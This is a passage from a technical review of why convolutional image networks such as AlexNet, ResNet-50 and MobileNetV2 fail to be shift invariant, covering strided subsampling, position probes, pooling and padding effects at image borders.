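Zhang had already scaled his results in a similar way, though only in the colours of a chart. In each layer of a VGG network trained on CIFAR-10, he measured the cosine distance between the shifted feature maps of an image and the feature maps of the shifted image. Because the distances had different ranges in different layers, he calculated the mean distance between two different images for each layer and set the colour scale to reach full red at half that distance. In the last layers, where the maps have shrunk to a single position and equivariance is the same as invariance, full red therefore corresponds to an invariance metric of about 0.5 or lower.

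The invariance metric also has weaknesses. When U is close to 1, small errors change it a lot. With U = 0.99, a change in T from 0.995 to 0.997 moves the metric from 0.5 to 0.7. For a completely collapsed network, the formula is zero divided by zero. The metric also uses the average similarity between different objects, whereas a search program returns the closest match. Even if most objects have a similarity of 0.60 to the query, one at 0.97 would rank above a shifted copy at 0.95. Finding such errors requires running the search itself, as Shifman and Weiss did when they checked which picture a shifted query retrieved.

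### Reading position from similar vectors

Vectors with a high cosine similarity can still contain precise information about position. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98. If the second entry is positive when the object is on the left and negative when it is on the right, a program can read the object's side from that entry without error.

Lee and colleagues' heatmaps could not show whether the features change with position randomly or systematically. To test this, they trained two linear classifiers for each object. One predicted from the feature vector whether the patch was in the left or right half of the frame, and the other whether it was in the top or bottom half. They used stratified five-fold cross-validation, which means they divided the images into five parts with the same proportion of images from each half of the frame, trained the classifier on four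 parts and tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until every part had been the test set once. If the network were perfectly invariant, the classifiers could only guess and would be right 50% of the time.

The table gives their average accuracy, in percent, for the networks without anti-aliasing.

| Network and layer | Left or right, large patch | Left or right, small patch | Top or bottom, large patch | Top or bottom, small patch |
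|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet fc6 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 89.8 | 89.7 |
| AlexNet fc7 | 99.5 | 98.5 | 89.6 | 89.6 |
| AlexNet fc8 | 98.4 | 96.6 | 89.6 | 89.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 99.2 | 98.0 | 88.9 | 89.3 |
| MobileNetV2 | 98.9 | 98.4 | 88.4 | 89.9 |

The anti-aliased networks gave similar results, with accuracies between 95.9% and 99.8% for left or right. A linear classifier can therefore recover the object's horizontal position even from the category scores of fc8 and ResNet-50. For the large patch in fc8, the classifier was wrong for 1.6% of images. If all these errors were next to the middle of the frame, they would fill a strip less than two pixels wide.

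Cosine similarity depends on how much of the feature vector changes, while classifier accuracy depends on how consistently it changes, so the two measures rank AlexNet's layers differently. The vectors of fc7 change less than those of fc8, but the classifiers predict the side more accurately from fc7. The accuracy figures also suggest that a new classifier trained on pre-trained features can use position as a clue if, for instance, one class is mostly on the left in the training pictures.

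Lee and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each object, so their accuracy figures show only that position can be read from the features once the object is known. They do not show whether being on the left changes a dog's vector in the same way as a clock's. Training a classifier on some objects and testing it on others would answer this.

### A check on the top-bottom accuracy

The lower accuracy for top and bottom puzzled Lee and colleagues because the features change more when an object moves vertically, which should make vertical position easier to read from them. They suggested that horizontal shifts change fewer entries but in a more meaningful way, while vertical shifts cause larger changes that are less correlated with position.

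The top-bottom results could easily come from a limit in the test instead. Across five layers, with and without anti-aliasing, and two patch sizes, all 20 top-bottom accuracies fall between 88.4% and 90.0%, and the average standard deviation between folds is always between 0.118 and 0.130. Left-right accuracy varies much more between layers, and its standard deviation is never above 0.056. It would be strange for such different networks to encode vertical position almost equally badly.

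The order of the images could create this limit. Suppose the program saved them row by row from the top left and did not shuffle them before making the folds. The large patch has 100 rows of positions, 50 labelled top and 50 bottom, so each fold contains a block of ten neighbouring rows from each half. Assume also that the exact row can be recovered from the features, and that the classifier places its boundary halfway between the nearest top and bottom rows in its training images. The table shows the result.

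| Fold | Test rows, top half | Test rows, bottom half | Boundary after row | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–10 | 51–60 | 55 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 11–20 | 61–70 | 50 | 1 |
| 3 | 21–30 | 71–80 | 50 | 1 |
| 4 | 31–40 | 81–90 | 50 | 1 |
| 5 | 41–50 | 91–100 | 45 | 0.75 |

In the first fold, the training images include no rows from 51 to 60, so the boundary lands in the middle of that gap and the classifier labels rows 51 to 55 as top. In the last fold, it labels rows 46 to 50 as bottom for the same reason. The average accuracy is 0.90, with a standard deviation of 0.12. The small patch has 150 rows and gives the same values, because the gap is always a fifth of one half. The left-right test would not have this problem, because each of its folds leaves out whole rows and the training images still include every horizontal position. A perfect classifier would score 1 in all five folds of that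 test.

Even a classifier that read vertical position perfectly would therefore get almost exactly the accuracy and spread that Lee and colleagues reported. This calculation does not prove that they made their folds this way. Their paper does not specify the order of the images or any shuffling. Shuffling is off by default in scikit-learn's *sklearn.model_selection.StratifiedKFold*, a common Python tool for making stratified folds, so a researcher could easily leave it off by accident. Their published code would show how they made the folds. Accuracies near 0.75 on the first and last folds and near 1 on the others would also confirm that they made them this way.

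If the calculation is right, the features encode vertical position about as well as horizontal position, which resolves the puzzle. The mismatch with DINOv2, which encodes vertical position better than horizontal, would also be unsupported, because it depends on the low top-bottom accuracy. The higher similarity for horizontal shifts would remain, since the heatmaps do not use folds.

Shuffling the images would not fully fix the problem. Neighbouring positions differ by only one pixel, so nearly every test image would have an almost identical image in the training set. A stricter test would hold out whole blocks of positions away from the middle of the frame, or train and test on different objects.

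### Adding and subtracting feature vectors

In their last experiment, Lee and colleagues made pictures of strawberries on a white background and added or subtracted AlexNet's feature vectors for two pictures. They turned the result back into an image with DeePSiM, a network that Dosovitskiy and Brox had trained to reconstruct pictures from AlexNet's activations. DeePSiM had been trained only on vectors of real pictures, so if the arithmetic works anyway, the vectors must contain a fairly orderly record of which objects are where.

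In the subtraction example, the starting picture has three strawberries, and the subtraction should remove the top two. With fc6, the reconstructed image has a noisy background but the right content, a single strawberry in the lower left. With fc7 and fc8, an extra strawberry appears in the lower right, where neither of the original pictures has one. With fc8, even the reconstruction of the unmodified starting picture shows at least four strawberries instead of three.

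In the addition example, the result should have two strawberries at the top and one in the lower right. The reconstructions from fc6 and fc7 match this closely. The one from fc8 lacks the top-left strawberry, although DeePSiM had reconstructed it correctly from the vector of the first picture. Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment with other objects and combinations. The results for fc6 consistently matched their expectations, while those for fc7 and fc8 were less consistent or plainly wrong. They concluded that deeper layers encode less spatial information.

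The simplified model with a shared part may explain the noise in the subtraction. Subtracting one vector from another removes both the object they have in common and the part that all pictures share, including whatever represents the white background. DeePSiM then has to reconstruct a picture from a vector without a background. If this explanation is correct, adding the vector of an empty white image to the result should restore the shared part and reduce the noise.

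fc8 can keep the rough position of a single object and still lose the arrangement of several, so the arithmetic doesn't necessarily contradict the position classifiers. The classifiers identified left or right from fc8 with up to 98.4% accuracy, but they only had to determine which half of the frame held a single object. The reconstruction needs the number of strawberries and the position of each. Losing that information would make sense for a layer that outputs one score per category, since two strawberries and three belong to the same category.

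The evidence for this loss is thin, however. Lee and colleagues judged the images by eye and discuss only two examples in detail. Some of the mistakes may also come from DeePSiM rather than AlexNet, because fc8 vectors have about a quarter as many entries as fc6 vectors, which makes reconstruction harder. Training linear classifiers to count the strawberries from each layer's vectors would show how much of the arrangement fc8 loses, without relying on a second network to reconstruct the images.

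## Why subsampling breaks invariance and produces the grid

A convolutional network that never subsamples and ends with a sum over all positions is exactly shift invariant. Azulay and Weiss prove this in a few lines, and their proof is the best argument for the old expectation that the architecture alone would make networks invariant. The proof also helps explain why real networks fail to be invariant, because a network that isn't invariant must break one of the proof's conditions.

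### The proof for a network without strides

Let r(x) be the response of a feature detector at position x. Azulay and Weiss call the response convolutional if moving the image by any distance δ moves the response by the same δ. The response to the moved image is then r(x − δ), and

Σ r(x − δ) = Σ r(x),

since both sums add up the same numbers in a different order. The definition covers whole stacks of layers, including rectification, because a chain of steps that each move with their input also moves with its input. Gabot, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Shift-Equivariant Complex-Valued Convolutional Neural Networks*, point out that the sum is only one option. A maximum, mean or product over all positions ignores order too and works equally well.

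The proof requires every layer to move its window one position at a time and the final pooling to cover the whole map. It also requires that nothing enter or leave at the border, because a value that slides out of the frame drops out of the sum. An infinite image meets this last condition, and so does a circular one, where whatever leaves on the right comes back on the left and the filters wrap around in the same way. Gabot and colleagues define invariance using circular shifts. Zhang used circular shifts and circular convolutions on small images so that any failure of invariance had to come from the network's own layers.

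Training is absent from these conditions, so the guarantee would hold even for random weights.

Azulay and Weiss also tested the guarantee. They trained two AlexNet-style networks on CIFAR-10, one with subsampling and one without, and evaluated them on images shrunk to sizes not used in training and placed on a black background. Both networks reached an accuracy of about 0.8, and the one without subsampling was perfectly invariant. However, Zhang estimates that removing the strides from a VGG network while keeping its function the same would multiply the computation in its second to fifth blocks by 4, 16, 64 and 256, respectively. Azulay and Weiss consider avoiding subsampling infeasible for larger images.

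### What a stride discards

Zhang illustrates the loss of shift invariance with a signal of eight numbers, 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1. Max pooling with a window of two and a stride of two turns it into 0 1 0 1. If the signal moves by one place, the result is 1 1 1 1. A global average after this layer would jump from 0.5 to 1, although the pattern is the same.

Zhang explains the loss of invariance by splitting max pooling into two operations. The layer first takes the maximum at every position, then discards every second result. The table shows the two operations separately, with the signal treated as circular.

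| Step | Original signal | Signal moved one place to the left |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 | 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 0 |
| Maximum at every position | 0 1 1 1 0 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 0 1 1 1 0 |
| Every second value kept | 0 1 0 1 | 1 1 1 1 |

In the middle row, the right-hand list is the left-hand list shifted by one place, and both sum to 6. The dense maximum is therefore equivariant, and subsampling alone breaks invariance. A strided convolution likewise consists of an ordinary convolution followed by subsampling.

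Gabot and colleagues give an example in which shifting the input changes the output's values, not just their positions. Max pooling turns the rising signal 0, 1, 2, 3, … into 1, 3, 5, …, but after a shift of one place it gives 2, 4, 6, …. They attribute this to the layer always keeping the same positions, regardless of the signal's content or shift.

Strided convolutions can fail even more severely. Azulay and Weiss describe a detector that responds only when part of an object, such as an eye, is exactly at the centre of its receptive field. With a stride of two, the feature map contains a response only when the eye is on an even pixel, and summing over the whole map can't recover the response lost when it is on an odd one.

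### Total stride and periodic invariance

Image-processing researchers knew this long before modern networks. Azulay and Weiss quote Simoncelli and colleagues, who wrote in 1992 that a system of convolution and subsampling cannot be literally translation invariant, except for shifts that are a multiple of every subsampling factor. Zhang calls this weaker property periodic-N invariance, meaning that the output is identical for shifts by multiples of N pixels and may differ for all others.

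To find N for a network with many strides, it helps to move all the subsampling to the end. Azulay and Weiss prove that subsampling an image by a factor s and then applying convolutions and rectifications gives the same result as applying them to the full image with filters spread out (dilated) by s, then subsampling. The dense maximum can be spread out in the same way. Repeating this for every stride turns the network into a dense, perfectly equivariant network followed by a single subsampling step. The factor of that step is the total stride, which is the product of all the strides.

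According to Zhang's list of subsampling layers, AlexNet has one convolution with stride 4 and three max-pooling layers with stride 2, so its total stride is 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 pixels. ResNet-50 has four convolutions and one max-pooling layer, all with stride 2, so its total stride is also 2⁵ = 32 pixels. MobileNetV2 has the same total stride, from five convolutions with stride 2, as does VGG, from five max-pooling layers with stride 2.

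A shift qualifies only if its horizontal and vertical parts are both multiples of 32, which is true of one shift in 32² = 1,024, or about 0.1%. For InceptionResNetV2, a larger network, Azulay and Weiss give a factor of 60, so one shift in 3,600 qualifies. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, the large patch qualifies when it is 0, 32, 64 or 96 pixels from the top-left anchor in each direction, which gives 16 of its 10,000 positions, including the anchor itself. The small patch qualifies at 25 of its 22,500 positions.

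ResNet-50 averages its last feature maps over all positions, so a shift of 32 pixels should leave the feature vector unchanged, apart from effects at the border. In AlexNet, the same shift moves the last feature maps by one cell, and fc6 then produces a different vector because it has a separate weight for every cell instead of averaging over them. Periodicity therefore holds for AlexNet's feature maps but not for the vectors that people extract.

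### How the total stride produces a grid

Ignoring the border for now, the dense part of the rearranged ResNet-50 produces a large map that moves exactly with the object. The subsampling step then keeps every 32nd position in each direction, always at the same places in the frame. When the object moves by one pixel, the map slides under these places and the step picks out a different set of values, with a different average. After 32 pixels it picks out the original set again. Each object therefore has at most 32 × 32 = 1,024 different feature vectors, which repeat across the frame, so a similarity heatmap shows the same small pattern repeated in a grid.

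Each tile should also have a finer structure, because ResNet-50 applies its five strides one after another. After the first stride, the features still shift with the input if the shift is an even number of pixels. After the second, the shift must be a multiple of four, and so on.

| Both parts of the shift are multiples of | Strides passed without damage | Share of all shifts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 in 4 |
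| 4 | 2 | 1 in 16 |
| 8 | 3 | 1 in 64 |
| 16 | 4 | 1 in 256 |
| 32 | 5 | 1 in 1,024 |

Three quarters of shifts break invariance at the first stride. Similarity is certain to peak every 32 pixels. One would also expect lower peaks every 16, 8 and 4 pixels, but these are not guaranteed, because a disturbance at the last stride could be larger than one at the first.

This account also explains why the grid remains after averaging over 200 objects. When the network subsamples, it keeps the same positions for every image, so all the objects realign with their anchor at the same distances.

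This explanation also predicts that the grid moves with the anchor. Lee and colleagues don't report whether it does, or how far apart their grid lines are, so we still need to check whether the spacing matches 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels. A Fourier transform of each heatmap would be enough to check the spacing.

### Evidence from layers and pooling sizes

Zhang showed the periods layer by layer in a VGG network, which he trained on the 32 × 32 pixel images of CIFAR-10 without shifting any of them. The network has five blocks of convolutions, each ending in a max-pooling layer, and he examined the dense maximum and the subsampling of each pooling layer separately. For each layer, he mapped the cosine distance that measures its departure from equivariance at all 32 × 32 = 1,024 circular shifts.

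The distance was zero for every shift in all layers up to and including the first dense maximum. After the first subsampling, it was zero only for even shifts, which form a pattern of dots on the map of distances. Each later subsampling step doubled the period, so the number of exact shifts falls from 256 after the first pooling layer to 64, 16, 4 and finally 1. At that point the total stride equals the width of the picture, and only the unshifted picture matches exactly. The loss occurs at the subsampling steps, and circular convolution rules out the border as a cause, so this is direct evidence that subsampling breaks invariance.

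Azulay and Weiss found a similar decline in networks trained on ImageNet. They trained a separate classifier on the output of each of many intermediate layers and measured how often a one-pixel shift changed its answer. This happened in fewer than 5% of cases for early layers and became more common with depth. They also followed the feature maps while an object moved vertically. In the example they show, the last layer of VGG-16 gave blurred responses that changed shape but kept roughly the same sum. Two newer networks gave sharper responses, which nearly matched the original ones after one shift and vanished after another. These results are consistent with the subsampling explanation, but they don't isolate strides as the cause because many other properties of the network also change with depth.

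Alabau-Bosque and colleagues tested this directly by varying the pooling size. They trained a simple network with global average pooling on the handwritten digits of MNIST and measured its accuracy as the digits moved. With a pooling size of 2, accuracy peaked at shifts that were multiples of 2 pixels and dropped in between. With pooling sizes of 3 and 4, the peaks were 3 and 4 pixels apart, respectively. This match between the period and the pooling size is hard to explain unless subsampling causes the drops.

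Alabau-Bosque and colleagues' results can't show whether the pooling window or the stride sets the period, because the two are equal in ordinary pooling layers and the paper uses the terms almost interchangeably. According to the theory, it is the stride. Testing pooling with a window of 3 and a stride of 2, as in AlexNet, would distinguish the two, and the period should then be 2.

They also found regular bands in a version of VGG-16 that averages the feature maps after every max-pooling layer and passes on all the averages. On digits enlarged to 128 pixels, this network lost at most about 0.04 in accuracy as the digits moved, while the unmodified network lost up to 1.0. The remaining loss formed vertical bands, so it depended mainly on the horizontal shift. Square windows work the same way in both directions, so the strides alone cannot explain the direction of the bands. The cause may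 be the upright strokes of handwritten digits, which change many more pixels when they move sideways than when they move up or down.

The theory also fits the fading of the grid in Lee and colleagues' anti-aliased networks, but it does not explain why the grid is clearer in AlexNet's fc8 than in fc6. There is no subsampling between these layers. The drift across the frame is much stronger in fc6 and might hide the grid on a shared colour scale, but the published averages are not enough to confirm this.

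### When subsampling does no harm

Strides do not always destroy invariance. Simoncelli and colleagues defined a weaker property, which they named shiftability, and Azulay and Weiss applied it to feature maps. A detector with subsampling factor s is shiftable if the values at the kept positions xᵢ are enough to reconstruct the response everywhere:

r(x) = Σᵢ B(x − xᵢ) r(xᵢ)

Here B is a fixed curve that fills in the gaps between the kept values. By the Shannon–Nyquist sampling theorem, which Azulay and Weiss use, this works if and only if the kept positions provide at least two samples per cycle of the highest frequency in r. With a stride of 2, the shortest cycle the feature map may contain is therefore four positions long.

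If the condition holds, global pooling over the kept positions is invariant. The proof sums both sides over all x:

Σₓ r(x) = Σᵢ r(xᵢ) Σₓ B(x − xᵢ) = K Σᵢ r(xᵢ)

The inner sum K is the same for every kept position, because it adds up the whole curve B wherever the curve is centred. This requires that the frame never cuts off the curve. The left side is the sum over the dense map, which is invariant by the first proof. The sum over the kept values is the dense sum divided by K, so it is invariant too.

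The sum over the kept values can be invariant even when the full condition fails. With a stride of 2, the sum is invariant if the values at even positions in the dense map have the same total as those at odd positions. In Zhang's example the totals are 2 and 4, so the sum is not invariant. A sharp response with the single value 4, like the eye detector's, gives a total of 4 on one set of positions and 0 on the other. If the same response is spread out as 1, 2, 1, both totals are 2, because the two 1s fall in the same set. The sum can therefore be invariant for a detector with a broad response even when the same stride makes it vary for a sharp one.

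Azulay and Weiss extend the result to images in which different parts move by different amounts, as when an animal changes its posture slightly. If each part and its detector's receptive field stay within a region that moves as a whole, global pooling of a shiftable map gives the same output.

In a purely linear network, blurring the input until it contained no detail too fine for the total stride would be enough to preserve invariance. It is not enough in a network with rectification, which can create new fine detail after the blur. In an example by Azulay and Weiss, a single 1 becomes 1, 4, 6, 4, 1 after blurring. A stride of two keeps either 4 and 4 or 1, 6 and 1, depending on the starting position, and both sets add up to 8. But if the next unit passes only values above 5, it outputs nothing in the first case and 6 in the second. Whether a layer is shiftable therefore depends on the network's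 learned weights and thresholds as well as its strides.

### When max pooling restores near-invariance

The harm max pooling does in Zhang's example depends on the width of the window. With a width of three, every window over 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 contains a 1, so the dense maximum is 1 everywhere and subsampling with a stride of two does not break shift invariance. However, the output no longer contains the pattern.

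Leterme, Polisano and colleagues worked out when something similar happens in the first layers of real networks in *On the Shift Invariance of Max Pooling Feature Maps in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022). Many filters in those layers resemble Gabor filters, which are small patches of parallel stripes with a certain direction and spacing. When a striped texture slides under such a filter, the response swings between positive and negative, so a fixed set of samples may fall on the peaks at one position and on the troughs at the next.

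The swing can be removed by adding a second filter whose stripes are offset by a quarter of a period and taking the modulus, which is the square root of the sum of the two squared responses. The modulus measures how strongly the stripes are present, regardless of their exact position, and Leterme and colleagues prove that it barely changes under small shifts. Standard networks do not compute the modulus, but the maximum over a window gives the height of the nearest crest, which is about equal to it. The window has to be wide enough to contain a crest and narrow enough that the texture stays much the same within it.

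In AlexNet and ResNet, the maximum covers only nine values, a 3 × 3 block whose neighbours are one convolution stride apart in the image (4 pixels in AlexNet, 2 in ResNet). If the nine values were evenly spread over the cycle of the stripes, one of them would always be within 20 degrees of a crest, and the maximum would be at least 94% of the modulus. But if the stripes in AlexNet repeat every 4 pixels, all nine values sit at the same point of the cycle. The maximum then equals a single sample, which can fall anywhere from crest to trough. In ResNet, this happens for stripes that repeat every 2 pixels.

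Their main theorem puts a limit on the average relative change of the pooled output when the image moves by u:

average change ≤ 2(1 + β) γ + κ‖u‖/2

The number γ measures how unevenly the nine values are spread over the cycle, κ is the width of the band of frequencies to which the filter responds, ‖u‖ is the horizontal plus the vertical shift in pixels, and β is a correction that shrinks with κ. The limit is loose. With the widest band that the theorem allows for AlexNet, κ = π/4, the last term alone is 0.39 for a one-pixel shift, so the limit allows a 39% change in the output even if the nine values are spread perfectly evenly. The theorem rests on a conjecture about β that Leterme and colleagues do not prove.

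Their experiment is more convincing than the bound. They applied a fixed family of Gabor-like filters covering all frequencies to greyscale versions of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, and to copies shifted sideways by one pixel. Max pooling differed most from the modulus at the frequencies identified by the theory, and its output was also unstable there. It was nearly invariant at most other frequencies, while the modulus was nearly invariant at every frequency.

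This result covers only part of a real network. Leterme and colleagues counted 26 Gabor-like filters among the 64 in AlexNet's first layer and 22 among the 64 in that of ResNet-34, a smaller relative of ResNet-50. These filters have only 67% (AlexNet) and 76% (ResNet-34) of their energy inside the band that the theory assumes. The analysis also stops after the first pooling layer, while AlexNet has two more pooling layers and ResNet-50 has three more strided convolutions. A strided convolution doesn't take a maximum, so it can't select the nearest crest as max pooling can. This could be one reason why the grid is so clear in ResNet-50 and in MobileNetV2, which has no max pooling, although AlexNet's fc8 also shows a clear grid.

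### The drift that strides cannot explain

Subsampling explains the grid well, but it cannot produce the slow decline in similarity across the frame. If strides were the only violation of the proof's conditions, ResNet-50's heatmap would consist of identical tiles, 32 pixels wide, and an object 96 pixels from the anchor would have exactly the same feature vector as one at the anchor. In Lee and colleagues' heatmaps, similarity instead declines over a path more than three tiles long for the large patch and more than four for the small one. Blurring before subsampling suppresses the grid, but the decline remains.

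The proof holds for any set of weights, so training alone cannot make the tiles differ in ResNet-50. The last fully connected layer cannot make them differ either, because its only input is the averages over all positions. That leaves the proof's condition about the border, which Zhang's circular images satisfy and ordinary images do not. Training can still determine how strongly the filters react to the border. In AlexNet, the position-specific weights of fc6 are a second possible source of the drift.

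## The view that image borders reveal absolute position

A convolutional filter treats pixels at the edge of an image differently from pixels in the middle. Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, argue that a network can use this difference to learn where an object is. It can learn a filter whose response to an object falls inside the feature map at most positions but outside it near one edge. The missing response still affects the output of global pooling, because it lowers the average and can lower the maximum.

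### A filter with three weights

Without padding, a filter with a left, a middle and a right weight fits in three places on a row of five pixels. The right weight never reaches the first two pixels, the left weight never reaches the last two, and the middle weight never reaches the first or the last. "Same" padding, the usual choice, adds one zero at each end, so the output is as long as the input. The right weight still misses the first pixel, and the left weight misses the last. Full padding adds two zeros at each end, which gives seven outputs and lets every weight reach every pixel.

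When one of a filter's weights misses a pixel, this matters if the filter depends on that weight. For example, suppose the weights are 0, 0 and 1, the row is black (zero) except for one bright pixel of value 1, and the network keeps only the largest output.

| Padding | Number of weights that reach pixels 1 to 5 | Largest output with the bright pixel in place 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 2 3 2 1 | 0 0 1 1 1 |
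| Same | 2 3 3 3 2 | 0 1 1 1 1 |
| Full | 3 3 3 3 3 | 1 1 1 1 1 |

With same padding, an output of 0 means that the bright pixel is at the left edge. Kayhan and van Gemert derive that, for any filter with 2k + 1 weights, pixel number a from the left edge is multiplied by a weights without padding and a + k weights with same padding, up to the full 2k + 1. Circular padding, which fills the border with pixels from the opposite end, also gives every pixel the full count, but it places distant parts of the image side by side.

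Kayhan and van Gemert's count does not account for the visible rim that full padding creates when the image background is not zero. A filter near this rim responds to a mixture of object and padding that occurs nowhere else. In *Position, Padding and Predictions*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) trained a single 3 × 3 filter layer on photographs to output the same map for every picture, with values rising from left to right. The correlation with the correct map was 0.01 without padding, 0.27 with one zero on each side and 0.40 with two. Two zeros are full padding for this filter, so position became easier to recover where the count would suggest that it disappears. The results are compatible because Kayhan and van Gemert tested position on black backgrounds, where the zeros blend in.

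### Experiments with position and padding

In their simplest experiment, Kayhan and van Gemert trained a network to tell whether an identical patch was in the top-left or bottom-right corner of an image. The network had one layer with a single 5 × 5 filter, same padding with zeros, rectification and global max pooling. It was always right, whereas a shift-invariant network would be right half the time.

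To test how far from the edge the effect reaches, they shrank 3,000 ImageNet photographs to 56 × 56 pixels and pasted each into opposite corners of a black 112 × 112 square, then added a black border of 0 to 512 pixels around the square. BagNet-33, a network in which each final response depends on at most 33 × 33 pixels, could distinguish the corners only near the edge. ResNet-18 could still distinguish them behind a 128-pixel border, which is wider than the 112 pixels between the centre of an ordinary 224-pixel image and its edge. Networks trained on the task from scratch worked with the widest borders. Networks with frozen ImageNet weights did better than networks with frozen random weights, so ordinary training on photographs seems to make the border's effect reach farther.

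Strides could also help to distinguish the corners, which are 56 pixels apart. That is not a multiple of ResNet-18's total stride of 32, so the patch lies differently on the sampling grid at different corners. This effect does not depend on the border's width, so it cannot explain why the task became harder as the border grew. A bigger limitation is that a classifier trained to find position can use a very small difference between feature vectors. The experiment therefore measures how far the border's influence reaches, but not how much it changes a feature vector.

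Another experiment tested whether networks use position when the task does not require it. Each image showed a red and a green block on a black background, and the network had to identify which one was on the left. In the training images, the blocks were always near the top when red was on the left and near the bottom when green was on the left. One test set kept this arrangement and the other reversed it. The table gives the accuracy in percent, averaged over ten runs.

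| Padding | Same arrangement | Reversed arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 | 0.2 |
| Same, zeros | 99.8 | 8.4 |
| Same, circular | 73.7 | 73.7 |
| Full, zeros | 89.7 | 89.7 |

Without padding, the network sorted the images almost entirely by height and ignored the order of the colours. Full padding lowered the score on the easy test by about ten points, but the network then had to learn the actual task.

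Kayhan and van Gemert also trained ResNets on 200 ImageNet classes and shifted the test images diagonally by up to 64 pixels. They measured consistency, the percentage of cases in which two random shifts of an image received the same label, and repeated the test with Zhang's anti-aliasing.

| Network | Same padding | Full padding | Same padding, anti-aliased | Full padding, anti-aliased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
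| ResNet-18 | 86.43 | 88.38 | 88.32 | 90.03 |
| ResNet-34 | 87.62 | 90.12 | 89.21 | 91.53 |
| ResNet-50 | 90.21 | 91.36 | 91.68 | 92.75 |
| ResNet-101 | 90.76 | 91.71 | 92.36 | 92.86 |

For ResNet-50, full padding alone gives a gain of 1.15 points, anti-aliasing alone 1.47, and both together 2.54. The combined gain is nearly the sum of the two, as one would expect if borders and subsampling were largely separate causes. Neither gain is large, however, and with both remedies ResNet-50 still changes its label in about 7% of cases.

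Full padding helped most when training data were scarce. With 50 images for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, it raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 26.4% to 31.1%. With the full dataset, the network performed about equally well with and without full padding.

### Weaker performance near the periphery

If borders disturb the features, networks should recognise objects less well near the edge. Wloka and Tsotsos (2020), in *An Empirical Method to Quantify the Peripheral Performance Degradation in Deep Networks*, tested this with a pre-trained Mask R-CNN, a network that finds and outlines the objects in a photograph. They pasted 284 cut-out objects into 34 large natural scenes at four sizes, which gave 15,920 test images. They kept each object fixed in its scene and moved an 800 × 800 pixel window around it, so that the object was sometimes in a corner of the window and sometimes near its centre.

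Detection fell most for the smallest objects, which were 40 pixels long. Their detection rate was roughly 10 to 15 percentage points lower near the border than in the centre, and the deficit extended up to 75 pixels inwards, a band that makes up about a third of the window. For 64-pixel objects, the drop was 7 to 10 points right at the edge and about 3 points across the wider band. For 96-pixel objects, it was 2 to 3 points along the edge and about 6 in the corners, and for 144-pixel objects it was less than 2 points even in the corners. Wloka and Tsotsos suggest that the drop is smaller for large objects because enough of their pixels lie outside the zone that padding affects.

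Wloka and Tsotsos did not vary the padding, so their experiment cannot isolate it as the cause. Moving the window also cuts off scenery on one side of the object, and the training photographs rarely show objects near an edge. Objects are especially rare in the upper corners of those photographs, yet Wloka and Tsotsos found no significant difference between the top and bottom of the window, which counts against the photographs as the main cause.

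In *Mind the Pad*, Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) changed the padding in a traffic-light detector built on an early MobileNet. The original detector found a plainly visible light in one frame of a road scene and missed it in the next. When they gave the network an all-zero image, the feature maps should have been uniform, but from the second layer on they had a rim of different values, which thickened from layer to layer and then spread inwards. In a band near the top of the image, this pattern lowered the detection score for one clearly visible light to 7%. With mirrored pixels instead of zeros as padding, the detector also found lights in this band. After retraining, its average precision rose from 49.58% to 57%, at the usual threshold of 50% overlap between predicted and true boxes.

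They also found that padding is often uneven. A filter three pixels wide that moves two pixels at a time over a row of 224 values, with a zero at each end, covers the left zero but never reaches the right one. ResNet and MobileNet have this problem at all five downsampling steps when the image is 224 pixels wide, so they effectively pad only the top and left. At 225 pixels the padding is even, and training at that size raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 75.65% to 76.01%. VGG networks avoid the problem because their pooling layers use no padding.

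Lopsided padding might partly explain why, in Lee and colleagues' tests, the top-left anchor had the highest average similarity of the four corners and the bottom-right anchor the lowest or joint lowest. Pixels at the bottom and right contribute to fewer computations in a network padded this way, so an object there might produce a less typical vector. Lopsided padding cannot be the whole explanation, because AlexNet does not pad its pooling layers, yet the gap between these two corners is nearly as large for its fc8 layer as for ResNet-50 with the small patch (0.026 against 0.029).

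### The white frame in the cosine test

The white background in Lee and colleagues' test probably makes the border more prominent, though this is inferred from how the networks process images and no published experiment has tested it. The PyTorch networks take images normalised by subtracting the ImageNet mean from each colour channel and dividing by the ImageNet standard deviation. With the usual constants, white becomes about 2.25 in red, 2.43 in green and 2.64 in blue, while the padding is 0. The white frame therefore has a strong edge on all four sides, and an edge-detecting filter responds there even when the frame is empty.

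An object near the border changes this response. In the top-left corner, the large patch covers 28% of the image's edge (250 of 896 pixels), so the step to zero there is from the object instead of from white. If the patch moves a few pixels inward, a thin white strip separates it from the padding, and deeper filters, which cover more of the image, respond to object, strip and padding together. Even when centred, the large patch is only about 50 pixels from each edge. ResNet-18 could distinguish corners behind a much wider border, so the edge may well influence the features at every position in the test.

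Changing the background colour would test this. The drift should be weaker on a background in the ImageNet average colour, which normalisation turns into zero, than on white, and stronger again on black, which becomes about −2. It would probably not disappear on the average colour, because each layer adds constants that make later feature maps non-zero even for an all-zero image, while the padding in those layers is still zero.

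Wider margins would test more directly whether the border causes the drift. The object could move over the same 100 × 100 positions with 64, 128 or 256 extra pixels of background on every side. These margins are multiples of 32, so the object's alignment with the strides would not change. ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2 accept larger frames because they average over positions. If the border causes the drift, the heatmap should flatten into repeating tiles as the margin grows. The object would also make up a smaller share of the average, which raises the similarity between any two images, so a fair comparison needs the invariance metric rather than the raw cosine.

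### How much of the drift borders explain

By the proof for shift-invariant networks, only the border can cause ResNet-50's drift from one 32-pixel tile to the next. The size of this drift depends on the trained weights, so the proof does not determine it. In AlexNet, fc6 is a second possible source, and no study has measured how much the border and fc6 each contribute to the heatmaps.

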